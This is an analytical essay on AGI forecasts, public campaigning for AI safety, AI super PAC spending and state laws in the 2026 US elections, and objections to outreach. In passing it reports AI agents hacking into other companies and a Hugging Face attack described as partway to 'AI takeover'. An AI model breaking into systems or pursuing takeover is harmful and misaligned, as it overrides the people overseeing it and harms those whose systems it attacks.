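The slower forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050, and the median superforecaster (a person with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) put it at 2047. Under the study's demanding definition, the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80%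 chance. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

The next table shows how long the programme would have left before the forecast date if a campaign starting in October 2026 took 5, 10 or 20 years to bring about a government decision.

| Forecast | Date | Decision in 2031 | Decision in 2036 | Decision in 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
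| Year-long tasks, from the AI Futures Project's growth rate | Late 2028 | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2028 | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Metaculus, general AI | October 2032 | About 1 year | Too late | Too late |
| Superforecasters, AGI | 2047 | About 16 years | About 11 years | About 1 year |
| Experts, AGI | 2050 | About 19 years | About 14 years | About 4 years |

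None of these dates is for superintelligence, which could follow within months or take decades more, so some of the "too late" entries may be too pessimistic. But programmes also take years to finish after a government decides to start them. The first atomic test came two and a half years after Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants, and the Moon landing came eight years after Kennedy's speech. If the experts' forecast is right, a 20-year lag would leave a safety programme half the time Apollo took, and nobody yet knows how to solve the safety problem.

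A median date is also a poor deadline. The median forecaster thinks that AGI, if it comes this century, is as likely to come before 2050 as after it. Even on the slow forecasts, then, a 20-year campaign has a substantial chance of finishing too late.

Campaigners have been addressing the general public for about three and a half years, since the spring of 2023. Apollo's advocates needed about that long between Sputnik and Kennedy's speech. A ten-year lag starting in 2023 would end in 2033 rather than 2036, which is still after both Metaculus dates.

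A lag as long as the climate movement's would be too long under every forecast in the table. Under the fast forecasts, the lag would have to be about as short as the atomic scientists' ten months, and they had the advantage of a bill already before Congress and a public that had just seen what the technology could do. A slowdown like the one in Plan A would push the dates back and give a safety programme the years it needs, but governments would have to agree to it first. If the fast forecasts are right, they have about two years to do so.

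## Has public concern about AI changed elections and laws?

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered only very large models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to publish a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, protect employees who reported dangers, and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer whose lack of reasonable care led to a catastrophe.

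Polls on SB 1047 gave different results depending on who paid for them. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that most Californians supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, used less favourable wording and found more opponents than supporters. Newsom said he objected to the bill because it judged a model by its size and cost instead of how people used it. He argued that smaller systems could be just as dangerous and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed the bill.

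The veto persuaded some advocates that even modest bills meet opposition, but later events only partly support that view. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker bill that Wiener had also written. It makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but leaves out the vetoed bill's yearly audits and shutdown requirement. That December, New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Illinois addressed a more immediate harm in August 2025 by banning companies from offering therapy by AI.

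There is little evidence that public pressure produced the California and New York laws. Most Californians seem to have supported SB 1047 too, so popularity can't explain why Newsom vetoed it but signed SB 53. The content had changed, and so had the views of people he listened to. After the veto, he asked a group of academics for advice. SB 53 drew on their report, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Public concern may have kept the subject on the legislature's agenda, but a change in elite opinion seems to better explain why SB 53 succeeded.

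### The fight over Alex Bores

These laws gave the AI industry a reason to spend money on elections. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on a campaign if they don't coordinate with the candidate, took opposite sides. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws, while Public First (unrelated to the polling firm of the same name) wants stricter regulation.

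| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman |
| Spending in the 2026 elections | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races then undecided |
| New York's 12th District | About $15 million for Bores | Over $8 million against Bores |

The totals and the numbers of winners come from NDTV Profit (2026), and Public First reported its own figure. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that an independent tracker counted only $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The larger totals may include transfers to other committees and spending outside congressional races.

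Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Leading the Future, which disliked the law, spent money to defeat him. He lost, although Public First spent nearly twice as much to support him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination didn't go to an opponent of regulation.

This one race took about two-fifths of the two networks' spending on primaries. According to an analysis of federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on supporting or opposing Bores.

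Leading the Future also lost support as a result. Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million but dropped plans to give another $25 million after many of his employees objected. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, said he wouldn't donate again. By October, Sam Altman was saying that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

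### The results on 3 November

Democrats won both houses of Congress. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won House seats with help from Public First. Rutinel had centered his campaign on his record of regulating AI. Public First also transferred $3 million to a committee that supported Wiener, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

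The AI industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other close general-election race, and its candidate lost. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

Mississippi's Senate race was still undecided when the first tallies of winners appeared. Leading the Future had backed the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith. Several days after the vote, CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026) reported that she had lost to Colom. Leading the Future can therefore finish with at most 42 winners out of 48.

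A candidate who accepts a group's help doesn't always adopt its views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, but he endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and has said that AI could "destroy our kids".

### Why don't win rates settle who won?

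Leading the Future won about 85% of its races and Public First about 59%. These figures are weak evidence of which group persuaded more voters, because each group chose its own races.

A super PAC's overall success rate can be misleading. The spokesman for Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry, claimed a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated Fairshake's races by how competitive they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were in doubt. About half of its money went to candidates who lost.

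Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. Suppose that, before it spent anything, 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning and the other eight had an even chance. The expected number of winners would be:

40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.5 = 42

These probabilities are invented, but they show that a group could match Leading the Future's record without changing the result of a single race. Similarly, 17 candidates with a 60% chance each would produce about ten winners, which is what Public First got. A fairer test would compare the number of winners with the number that independent forecasters expected before the money arrived. Even that test would be imperfect, because donors may know things about a candidate that forecasters don't.

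Comparing candidates who shared a party but had different backers gives a better clue. In a tally of the closest races cited by Stan, most Republicans lost whether the industry's side or Public First backed them. If many voters had been choosing between strict and lenient AI policies, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better. Few voters probably knew who paid for the advertisements, and party seems to have mattered much more.

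### What did voters say about AI?

NDTV Profit, citing NBC's exit poll, reported that two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. That figure is probably too high. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* put the share at 65% among people who voted for a Democratic House candidate, based on final data from a poll by the research company SSRS for CNN. For the national figure to reach two-thirds, Republican voters would have to be more pessimistic than Democratic ones, and other polls have found the opposite.

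In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll in October, 47% of Republicans said AI was bad for society. If Republican voters answered the exit poll about the same way, and each party had half the voters, the national figure would be (65% + 47%) / 2, or 56%. The state results are close to this estimate, with 58% in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi expecting AI to hurt society, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026).

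The networks' figures may not be independent. In the 2025 state elections, CBS News, ABC, the Associated Press, CNN, Fox News and NBC all used the same SSRS poll. If the networks shared a poll again in 2026, similar numbers from CNN, CBS and NBC would count as only one finding.

How much AI mattered to people's votes depends even more on the question.

| What pollsters measured | Whose answers | Result |
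|---|---|---|
| AI and data centres as the most important issue in the vote for Congress | The electorate, October | Less than 1% |
| Rank of AI and data centres among 11 issues | Voters, in a Gallup poll | 10th |
| AI data centres as crucial to the vote | Democratic House voters | Fewer than 3 in 10 |
| AI and data centres as a crucial or major factor | Voters in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi | 55%, 57% and 53% |
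| Opposition to a data centre in the community | Democratic House voters | 88% |

These results can all be true, because someone can call an issue a major factor and still rank several others above it. Among Democratic House voters, 62% called government corruption crucial and 59% said the same of the cost of living, about twice the share who said it of data centres.

The rows also show how easily a campaigner can overstate how much AI matters to voters. A campaigner could tell a senator that more than half of Ohio's voters took AI into account, without mentioning that almost nobody put it first. For the opinion-first strategy, the number of voters who would change sides over AI matters most, and none of these questions measures it.

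### AI companies, data centres or Donald Trump?

Several Democrats and campaigners described the result as a vote against the AI industry. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign". In his victory speech after the Georgia Senate race, Jon Ossoff attacked technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning that their own products could cause human extinction. His willingness to talk about extinction on election night suggests that the Overton window has widened since 2023.

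But voters didn't have a simple choice between AI companies and their critics. Public First gets some of its money from people at an AI company, and both networks promote AI in general. Anthropic itself has given millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money doesn't go to elections. Some of the industry's strongest critics also had other causes. Andrews, for example, campaigned on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools.

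People in ten states voted directly on local measures to restrict data centres, and they approved nearly all of them. Stan counts 40 approvals out of 41. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, count 44 out of 47, with 77% of about 266,000 votes favouring restrictions. These measures are better evidence than the results for candidates because they separate opinion on data centres from opinion on the parties.

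These results still don't represent the country, because fewer than 300,000 people voted on the measures, 21 of the measures were in Ohio, and a measure usually reaches the ballot only where residents have already organised. Some measures were bans or moratoriums, while others only changed zoning or required extra approval.

The reasons people give for opposing data centres are also mostly local. In August, survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults to explain their views in their own words. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (republished by Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, more than mentioned electricity and water costs.

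The same researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. This is the best evidence that the issue helped Democrats, but it can't establish whether the opposition or the voting intention came first. Someone who had already decided to vote against Trump's party might have turned against data centres because Trump praised them. Dislike of Trump could also have caused both, and controlling for party doesn't fully rule that out.

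Slade and colleagues point to at least 47 candidates who supported a national moratorium on data centres and won seats in Congress, including 17 who took a seat from the other party. The list leaves out candidates who supported a moratorium and lost, so nobody can tell from it whether the policy helped. Many of the 47 would have won easily on any platform.

A Democratic wave explains much of the result without any effect from concern about AI. CBS News (2026) reported early exit-poll results in which 38% of voters approved of Trump and about three-quarters were at least dissatisfied with the country's direction. More than twice as many voters said their finances had got worse as said they had improved, and most thought the war with Iran was a mistake. Of those who voted for Democratic House candidates, 98% disapproved of Trump.

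Democrats won in both Mississippi, which Trump had carried by 20 points, and South Carolina, which he had carried by 18. The South Carolina winner attacked her opponent over data centres, while Colom campaigned in Mississippi on the cost of living and healthcare. Colom's win shows that a Democrat could win a very Republican state without making AI the centre of the campaign. But two races are too few to rule out an effect from AI, and just over half of Mississippi's voters called it an important factor.

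How Republicans voted is another reason to doubt that AI decided the election. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most of them also oppose a data centre in their own area, yet they overwhelmingly voted for their party. Evidently the issue didn't matter enough to them to override party loyalty. It may have tipped some close races, particularly in Ohio and Texas, where winning Democrats campaigned hard on it. The evidence for a national effect is weaker, and nothing in the exit polls shows that people changed their vote because of superintelligence.

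Politicians may still treat the election as a warning. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Joe Biden, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than the industry's money. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, thinks candidates of both parties will have to be critical of technology companies in 2028. Both men want stricter rules, so they have an interest in presenting the election this way. But if enough legislators believe them, they can change policy even if AI decided very few races.

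### What has the federal government done?

The main federal steps on superintelligence in 2026 came before the election. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Pulse of NH uses Trump's word for it, a "constitution", and says the companies use it to police themselves. On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

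None of these announcements creates a safety programme with its own money and legal authority. The dialogue could lead to an agreement, but talking about incidents doesn't limit what either country builds. Companies are supposed to check themselves under the accord, which gives the government no power to stop them. The Force is the most plausible beginning of a programme, because it puts one official in charge. To become one, it would need a budget for safety research, the power to inspect or restrain companies, and instructions to put safety ahead of winning a race with China. An announcement can't supply the budget or the power, because a president needs Congress to approve large sums and most new powers over business.

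The new Congress could provide both in principle. Democrats will hold at least 55 seats in the Senate (Alaska's race was still undecided when Mississippi's result came in). Most bills need 60 votes there to overcome a filibuster, so supporters would need up to five Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 Senate votes, including up to 12 Republicans, and two-thirds of the House. Soon after the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed to the 60-vote rule and advised supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition.

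The same obstacles can protect existing regulation. Leading the Future wants national rules that override state laws, but both houses would have to approve them, and Democrats can now refuse. The election may therefore have done more to preserve the laws in California and New York than to bring a federal law closer. Cato expects more state bills if Congress is deadlocked, and states have already considered over 1,000 AI-related bills in their last two sessions.

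After the vote, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national ban on data centres. Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas for technology executives, and Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, wanted to protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad. Hearings could reveal what companies know about the danger, and a ban would slow them down while it lasted, but none of these proposals would fund research into controlling superintelligence.

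Some of the new members have more relevant interests. Wiener has already written two bills on catastrophic risk. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat supported by Public First, co-chairs her party's House commission on AI and wants federal technical standards. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First also supported, has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks. A small group like this can write the detailed proposals that officials use in a crisis, but it can't pass them alone.

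### Did voters or incidents cause it?

The order of events suggests that incidents and warnings from the companies mattered more than polls. Most Americans had favoured some kind of restraint since 2023, but the White House did not announce its accord, the dialogue with China and the Force until the autumn of 2026. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies, employees of AI companies had published "Pacing the Frontier", and several chief executives had called for a slower pace. Public opinion had changed much less over the same period.

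Public concern may still have contributed to the accord. It came five weeks before an election in which data centres had become a liability for Republicans, and a voluntary agreement is an easy way for a president to look responsive. Without pressure from voters, the government might have done nothing. People outside the White House can't easily tell how much each consideration mattered, but Trump's dismissal of warnings about AI makes it hard to believe he changed his mind about the danger.

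Local restrictions on data centres are the clearest case of public opinion turning into policy. Residents objected, put the question on the ballot and voted the restrictions in. The federal measures on superintelligence have no comparable link to voters, who haven't had a chance to vote on whether anyone should build it or on whether to pay to make it safe.

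## What are the main objections, and how are they answered?

Many critics of public campaigning take the dangers of AI seriously. They fear that publicity will speed up an AI race, use up advocates' credibility or produce the wrong laws. Some also doubt that a few advocates have the right to prepare the public for a project it never asked for.

### Publicity could speed up the race

Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, accuses campaigners of accelerating the technology they wanted to slow down. He argues that they gave AI companies free publicity by announcing that language models would soon transform the world, and helped convince the White House that the models were vital to the nation. He thinks this may partly explain a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei resisted mass surveillance and drones with no human in control, and Pete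 Hegseth, who runs the US military, turned to a more compliant OpenAI.

Marcus is guessing at Hegseth's motives. The companies were making the same promises with much larger advertising budgets, and even without campaigners, a military would probably have noticed a technology that can write software and break into computers.

An older case is harder to dismiss. Hagey (2025) reports in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky strongly influenced Thiel's early investments in AI, inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders and helped connect the company with Thiel. In 2023 an opponent of mass outreach pointed out that people worried about unsafe AI had founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three leading companies. Another advocate replied that a hedge fund or a less careful technology company might otherwise have led the field. Either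 way, founders and investors started this part of the race years before anyone campaigned among voters, so the episode is better evidence against persuading elites than against persuading the public.

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, questions whether racing makes sense at all for someone who understands the danger. She models the choice as a game between two players, who could be countries. Building powerful AI costs one unit. If only one country builds and nothing goes wrong, it takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs each country ten units. On average, a country can expect the following:

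| | The other country doesn't build | The other country builds |
|---|---|---|
| It builds | −1 | −6 |
| It doesn't build | 0 | −10 |

Each country does best by copying the other. If both hold back, neither has a reason to start, but if one builds, the other will too.

The result depends on p, the chance of disaster. Building alone is worth 9(1 − p) − 11p, or 9 − 20p, so a country gains by starting a race only if p is below 45%. If its rival is already building, it gains by joining unless p is above 90%.

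Grace's numbers are invented, and extinction would be far worse than a loss of ten units. If it were a loss of 80 units, starting a race would stop being worthwhile at a 10% chance of disaster instead of 45%. The threshold for joining a rival's race would still be 90%, because in this model a second builder adds nothing to the danger. A campaign that makes people understand the danger can therefore stop a country from starting a race, but convincing one country won't end a race that has already begun. To end one, the campaign has to help produce an agreement between rivals. Karnofsky's worry about people who learn only that AI is powerful fits this model, since someone who thinks the chance of disaster is near zero will always want to build.

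*The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* describes how the US government might respond as it learns more about superintelligence. A government that pays little attention to superintelligence may still slow AI down because voters worry about jobs or children. If it realises that superintelligence could give one country a decisive advantage, it is likely to treat China as the threat and race. It will see its own project as a danger only if it also understands that nobody may be able to control the system. The valley is the middle stage, where the government understands the advantage but not the danger. A campaign could bring a government to this stage without getting it any further.

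Some events in 2026 fit the objection that publicity could draw governments into a race. Trump's administration now talks openly about superintelligence, but he has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage, as AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports. But his government has also opened a dialogue with China on the subject, which is hard to explain if it sees only a race. Since both governments already know that AI is powerful, more publicity is unlikely to attract them to it. The objection was stronger in 2013, when secrecy might still have kept governments from learning how powerful AI could be.

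### What if the warnings look like false alarms?

In 2023, soon after the heads of the main AI companies signed the statement on extinction, one advocate worried that the warnings had succeeded too early. The advocate thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, and expected that by 2028 people would have seen its benefits and some ordinary harms, and might remember the alarm of 2023 as slightly silly. Politicians who had risked their reputations on it would be embarrassed just as the real danger approached and advocates needed their support again.

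The advocate advised saying openly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, and working with people who campaigned on present harms, since they might soon seem to have been right. Others wanted as much press coverage as possible. One of them argued that people take an issue more seriously the more they hear about it, so getting the details right mattered less.

The main reply was that AI would keep improving, and people who saw impressive new systems every year would be unlikely to conclude that the warnings were nonsense. The advocate who had raised the worry agreed that this was a strong counterargument. Someone else thought that if AI was useful and nothing terrible happened, impressive systems could instead lead people to trust AI more and accuse the "doomers" of having delayed something wonderful.

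The warnings of 2023 don't look silly so far, and the incidents of 2026 have mostly helped the people who gave them. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* presents the incidents as proof that the danger is real. It quotes Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and felt that it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

But the incidents haven't settled the argument about extinction. In the Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because they all depend on assumptions nobody can test. He and his colleagues studied how AI might wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. They couldn't rule it out, but each route required human action and faced serious obstacles. The article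 blames the hacking on people who encouraged the agents and then stopped paying attention. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes journalists for treating anyone who works in the industry as an authority on its dangers, and says the industry has set the terms of the debate.

Even a correct warning will often look like a false alarm. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. If the true figure is 10%, there is a 90% chance that it won't happen.

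If you think a ten-year risk of 10% is as likely as a risk of zero, then after ten safe years you should still give the 10% estimate a 47% chance of having been right (0.9 / 1.9). If the estimate had been 90% instead, that chance would fall to 9% (0.1 / 1.1). A safe decade can therefore reduce confidence in a modest warning only slightly, provided people remember it was modest. Coxon's post said that people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and many readers will probably remember the date better than the "could".

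This problem affects Yudkowsky and Soares less than their confident tone suggests. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional, so ten years without a superintelligence wouldn't prove them wrong.

Specific warnings also seem to persuade some people who are unmoved by talk of extinction. TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate*, from December 2026, covers reports that AI may soon break the encryption that protects banks and governments. The columnist has seen no convincing evidence that a superintelligence will wipe out life on Earth, but takes the encryption warning seriously. Experts can check that warning within months, which makes it more persuasive but also riskier for advocates to exaggerate.

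### AI safety could become one party's cause

A reader of Transformer warned that campaigners who copy the tactics of the left could make AI safety part of a "lefty-activist omnicause". The reader added that a purely left-wing movement won't persuade a right-wing administration. Once people associate an issue with the other side, they may reject it without considering the argument. A law that only one party supports is also as vulnerable as the Inflation Reduction Act was.

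The reader thought conservatives would respond if campaigners appealed to their values. Many of them would hate a future in which nobody can improve their life through hard work and everyone depends permanently on government payments. As a precedent, the reader cited Trump supporters' part in resisting Senator Mike Lee's plan to sell public land. This approach is a promising way to win support for restraint, but it could turn conservatives against Plan A, in which most people lose their jobs.

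The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. In September 2026, the firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would pause the development of advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports support from 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. The nine-point gap is small for a bill by two of the best-known progressives in Congress, though it might grow once Republican politicians start attacking the bill by name. Institute for Family Studies' *The Coming War Over AI Will Define The 2026 Midterms* (2025) described divisions over AI within both parties and the technology industry, so campaigners may find allies in each party.

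Party gaps on AI also vary with the subject. In the October poll reported by The Pulse of NH, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality. The figures were 68% and 55% for the risk that people would lose the ability to make decisions without AI. A campaign about billionaires would therefore start with a much larger party gap than one about human control.

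Campaigners can't fully control whether AI becomes a partisan issue. Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) predicted that the political divide over AI would probably depend on unpredictable events and how partisans exploited them. Both parties now have reasons to exploit the divide. AP found that 67% of Americans disapprove of Trump's handling of AI, which tempts Democrats to claim the issue. Trump's use of the word "hoax" gives his supporters a reason to dismiss it. A campaign can recruit Republican sponsors and avoid messages that appeal to only one side, but it can't prevent a president from taking a position.

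### Simple messages, wrong demands

Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* says that researchers' warnings about extinction may well lead to pauses on data centres. A researcher may describe how a system smarter than people might pursue its own goals, but most of that argument is lost by the time a politician hears that voters dislike AI and proposes to stop a construction project.

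Some AI safety researchers made a harsher criticism before the events of 2026. They expected mass outreach to leave most people with false beliefs that happened to imply AI was dangerous. The public might then support a slowdown, but for reasons that wouldn't help anyone decide which systems to slow down or when to stop.

One commenter on Grace's essay gave the example of people who worry about privacy but think talk of AI takeover is nonsense. They will ask for privacy laws rather than limits on the computing power used in a training run, because such limits do nothing for privacy. Another commenter guessed that even a ban on expensive training runs could backfire, since researchers might work on more efficient methods instead and reach dangerous AI sooner.

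Defenders of outreach reply that vague public fears have slowed technologies before, including genetically modified crops and nuclear power. One defender said the public has had less success against fossil fuels because the whole economy already depended on them, whereas governments could restrict modified crops without much immediate economic harm. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so nobody depends on it, although investors have committed a great deal of money to building it.

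The same history also supports the objection. Germany closed its last nuclear plants during an energy crisis, and critics complained that it burned coal in their place. Public fear stopped nuclear power there but was too imprecise to ensure that something safer replaced it.

A campaigner can partly solve the problem by choosing an argument that remains true when people shorten it. One advocate suggested saying that companies are trying to build something smarter than humans, that the best experts disagree about whether this is safe, and that an unnecessary delay would be a much smaller mistake than extinction. A listener who remembers only "the experts disagree, so wait" still has the main point. The argument doesn't depend on a particular story about how AI might kill people, so an error in one story wouldn't discredit it.

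A short message works for a pause, but there seems to be no equally short one for a safety programme. "Pay for research into controlling AI" sounds much like "pay for AI research", and the difference is the kind of detail that gets lost. The lost-content objection therefore damages the original opinion-first strategy more than it damages campaigns for restraint.

In rare cases, a frightening message can lead to violence. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the suspect had told journalists beforehand that AI would probably end the human race. Abrams argues that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more extreme actions to prevent it, and that AI industry leaders have often spread apocalyptic stories about AI themselves. One attack can't show how often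 this happens, but it gives campaigners a reason to condemn violence clearly and to offer frightened people something lawful to do.

### Do officials and scientists matter more?

The commenter who used the example of privacy also thought that campaigners had misidentified the obstacle, because the public was already somewhat worried but scientists and policymakers weren't. Near the end of his presidency, Barack Obama had asked scientific advisers about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and they had concluded that it described no immediate threat. The commenter expected officials to put economic growth and national security first as long as advisers, academics and journalists considered public fears confused.

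The commenter expected a very large response if those elites changed their minds. Governments that spend tens of billions of dollars on their chip industries could spend similar sums on interpretability, research into what happens inside AI models. Many leading AI researchers would apply for safety jobs. This is very close to the safety programme that Roko wanted, except that scientists rather than voters would make it possible.

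Others in the discussion disagreed. One replied that nobody knew what officials or voters wanted, and that both were changing their views quickly. Another had found for years that ordinary people easily understood the basic argument that anything smarter than us could outsmart us. Both relied mostly on conversations with taxi drivers and strangers at parties, as the first admitted. A third doubted that money alone would help, because a field that grows too quickly attracts people who only pretend to do useful work.

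Later events have partly tested the commenter's prediction. According to Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" included chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence. Few groups of experts would have more influence on AI. Yet Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* found in November that, apart from some short delays, the frontier remained "largely unpaced". The companies were still using their newest systems to build the next ones faster.

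Convincing the people who build AI was therefore not enough, because each company still had competitors. Officials could restrain all the companies at once, but most haven't tried. *The current AI strategic landscape* describes the same mismatch between polls that favour regulation and governments that increasingly favour acceleration. This supports the commenter's view that officials are the obstacle, but it doesn't show that advisers are the best way to influence them, since voters can remove officials whom scientists can't persuade.

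Whether advocates should campaign publicly probably depends on what they want. A minister and a few respected scientists may be able to create a research budget without a public campaign, as happened with the much larger budget of the Manhattan Project. Limits on AI companies seem much harder to achieve without public support, because a rich industry can lobby ministers, and scientists can't offer those ministers votes.

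### Who agreed to the project?

A more basic objection is that the strategy's supporters decide on a programme first and then try to make the public accept it. The other objections are about whether the strategy works.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Vox in 2023 that people discuss how carefully to build superhuman AI when they could say "We don't need AGI". She considers the decision to build it political. She argues that technologists who say they want to change everything about society should expect society to have a say, but that a few companies have become so powerful that the public can hardly refuse. Clark, who works for one of those companies, admitted he was uneasy about how much permission developers need before they change society irreversibly.

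Schwarz was criticising companies, but her argument also applies to advocates of safe superintelligence. The Friendly AI advocates assumed that somebody would build a superintelligence and wanted it to be a good one. A campaign that teaches people only how safe and unsafe versions differ treats the question of whether to build one at all as settled.

Its supporters can reply that people can't refuse a project they have never heard of, and many Americans didn't know that companies were trying to build superintelligence. Telling them gives them a choice, whatever the messenger hopes they will choose. Permission also matters more for superintelligence than it did for the printing press or the telegraph, whose inventors didn't ask for it, because those inventions couldn't have killed everyone. Governments have sometimes agreed on rules in advance when the stakes were high, as they did in the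 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which barred states from keeping nuclear weapons in space.

Whether informing people widens their choice depends on what happens when they say no. In the Data for Progress poll, 68% of likely voters supported the bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, and 25% opposed it. This isn't yet an informed refusal. The bill also included a temporary pause, and some respondents may have wanted only that. A fairer test would let people hear both sides first, including what people might lose under a ban. CBS News found that Americans expect AI to bring medical breakthroughs, and a permanent ban might prevent some of them.

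Suppose people heard all of this and 68% still wanted a permanent ban, even on a superintelligence that experts had declared safe. The advocates' message would have led to the opposite of the programme they wanted. They could accept the result, or try openly to change people's minds while the ban remained in force. If they would instead look for a way around the ban, perhaps through a secret project or a country with weaker laws, they were never offering the public a choice.

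Some advocates would find a refusal to build superintelligence hard to accept. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* reports Bostrom's view that never building AGI would be tragic, and that there is now a small chance that alarm about AI will lead to this. He adds that AGI could help protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases. Others point to people alive today who may die of illnesses that a more advanced AI could have cured.

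A commenter on the same article replied that excessive caution is the safer mistake. If people give up AGI and later regret it, they have perhaps a thousand years to change their minds, whereas nobody can correct a mistake that kills everyone. Even a ban described as permanent is a law that a later legislature can repeal. This is a good reason to respect a refusal, though it does little for people who would die while the ban was in force.

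A majority in one country also can't consent on behalf of everyone else. The anthropologist Kathryn Denning, discussing messages to extraterrestrials, asked why her opinion should matter more than that of a six-year-old girl in Namibia, who has just as much at stake. No campaign could realistically get the whole world's consent. But this objection is stronger against building a superintelligence than against refusing to build one, because a country that refuses leaves the decision open for others.

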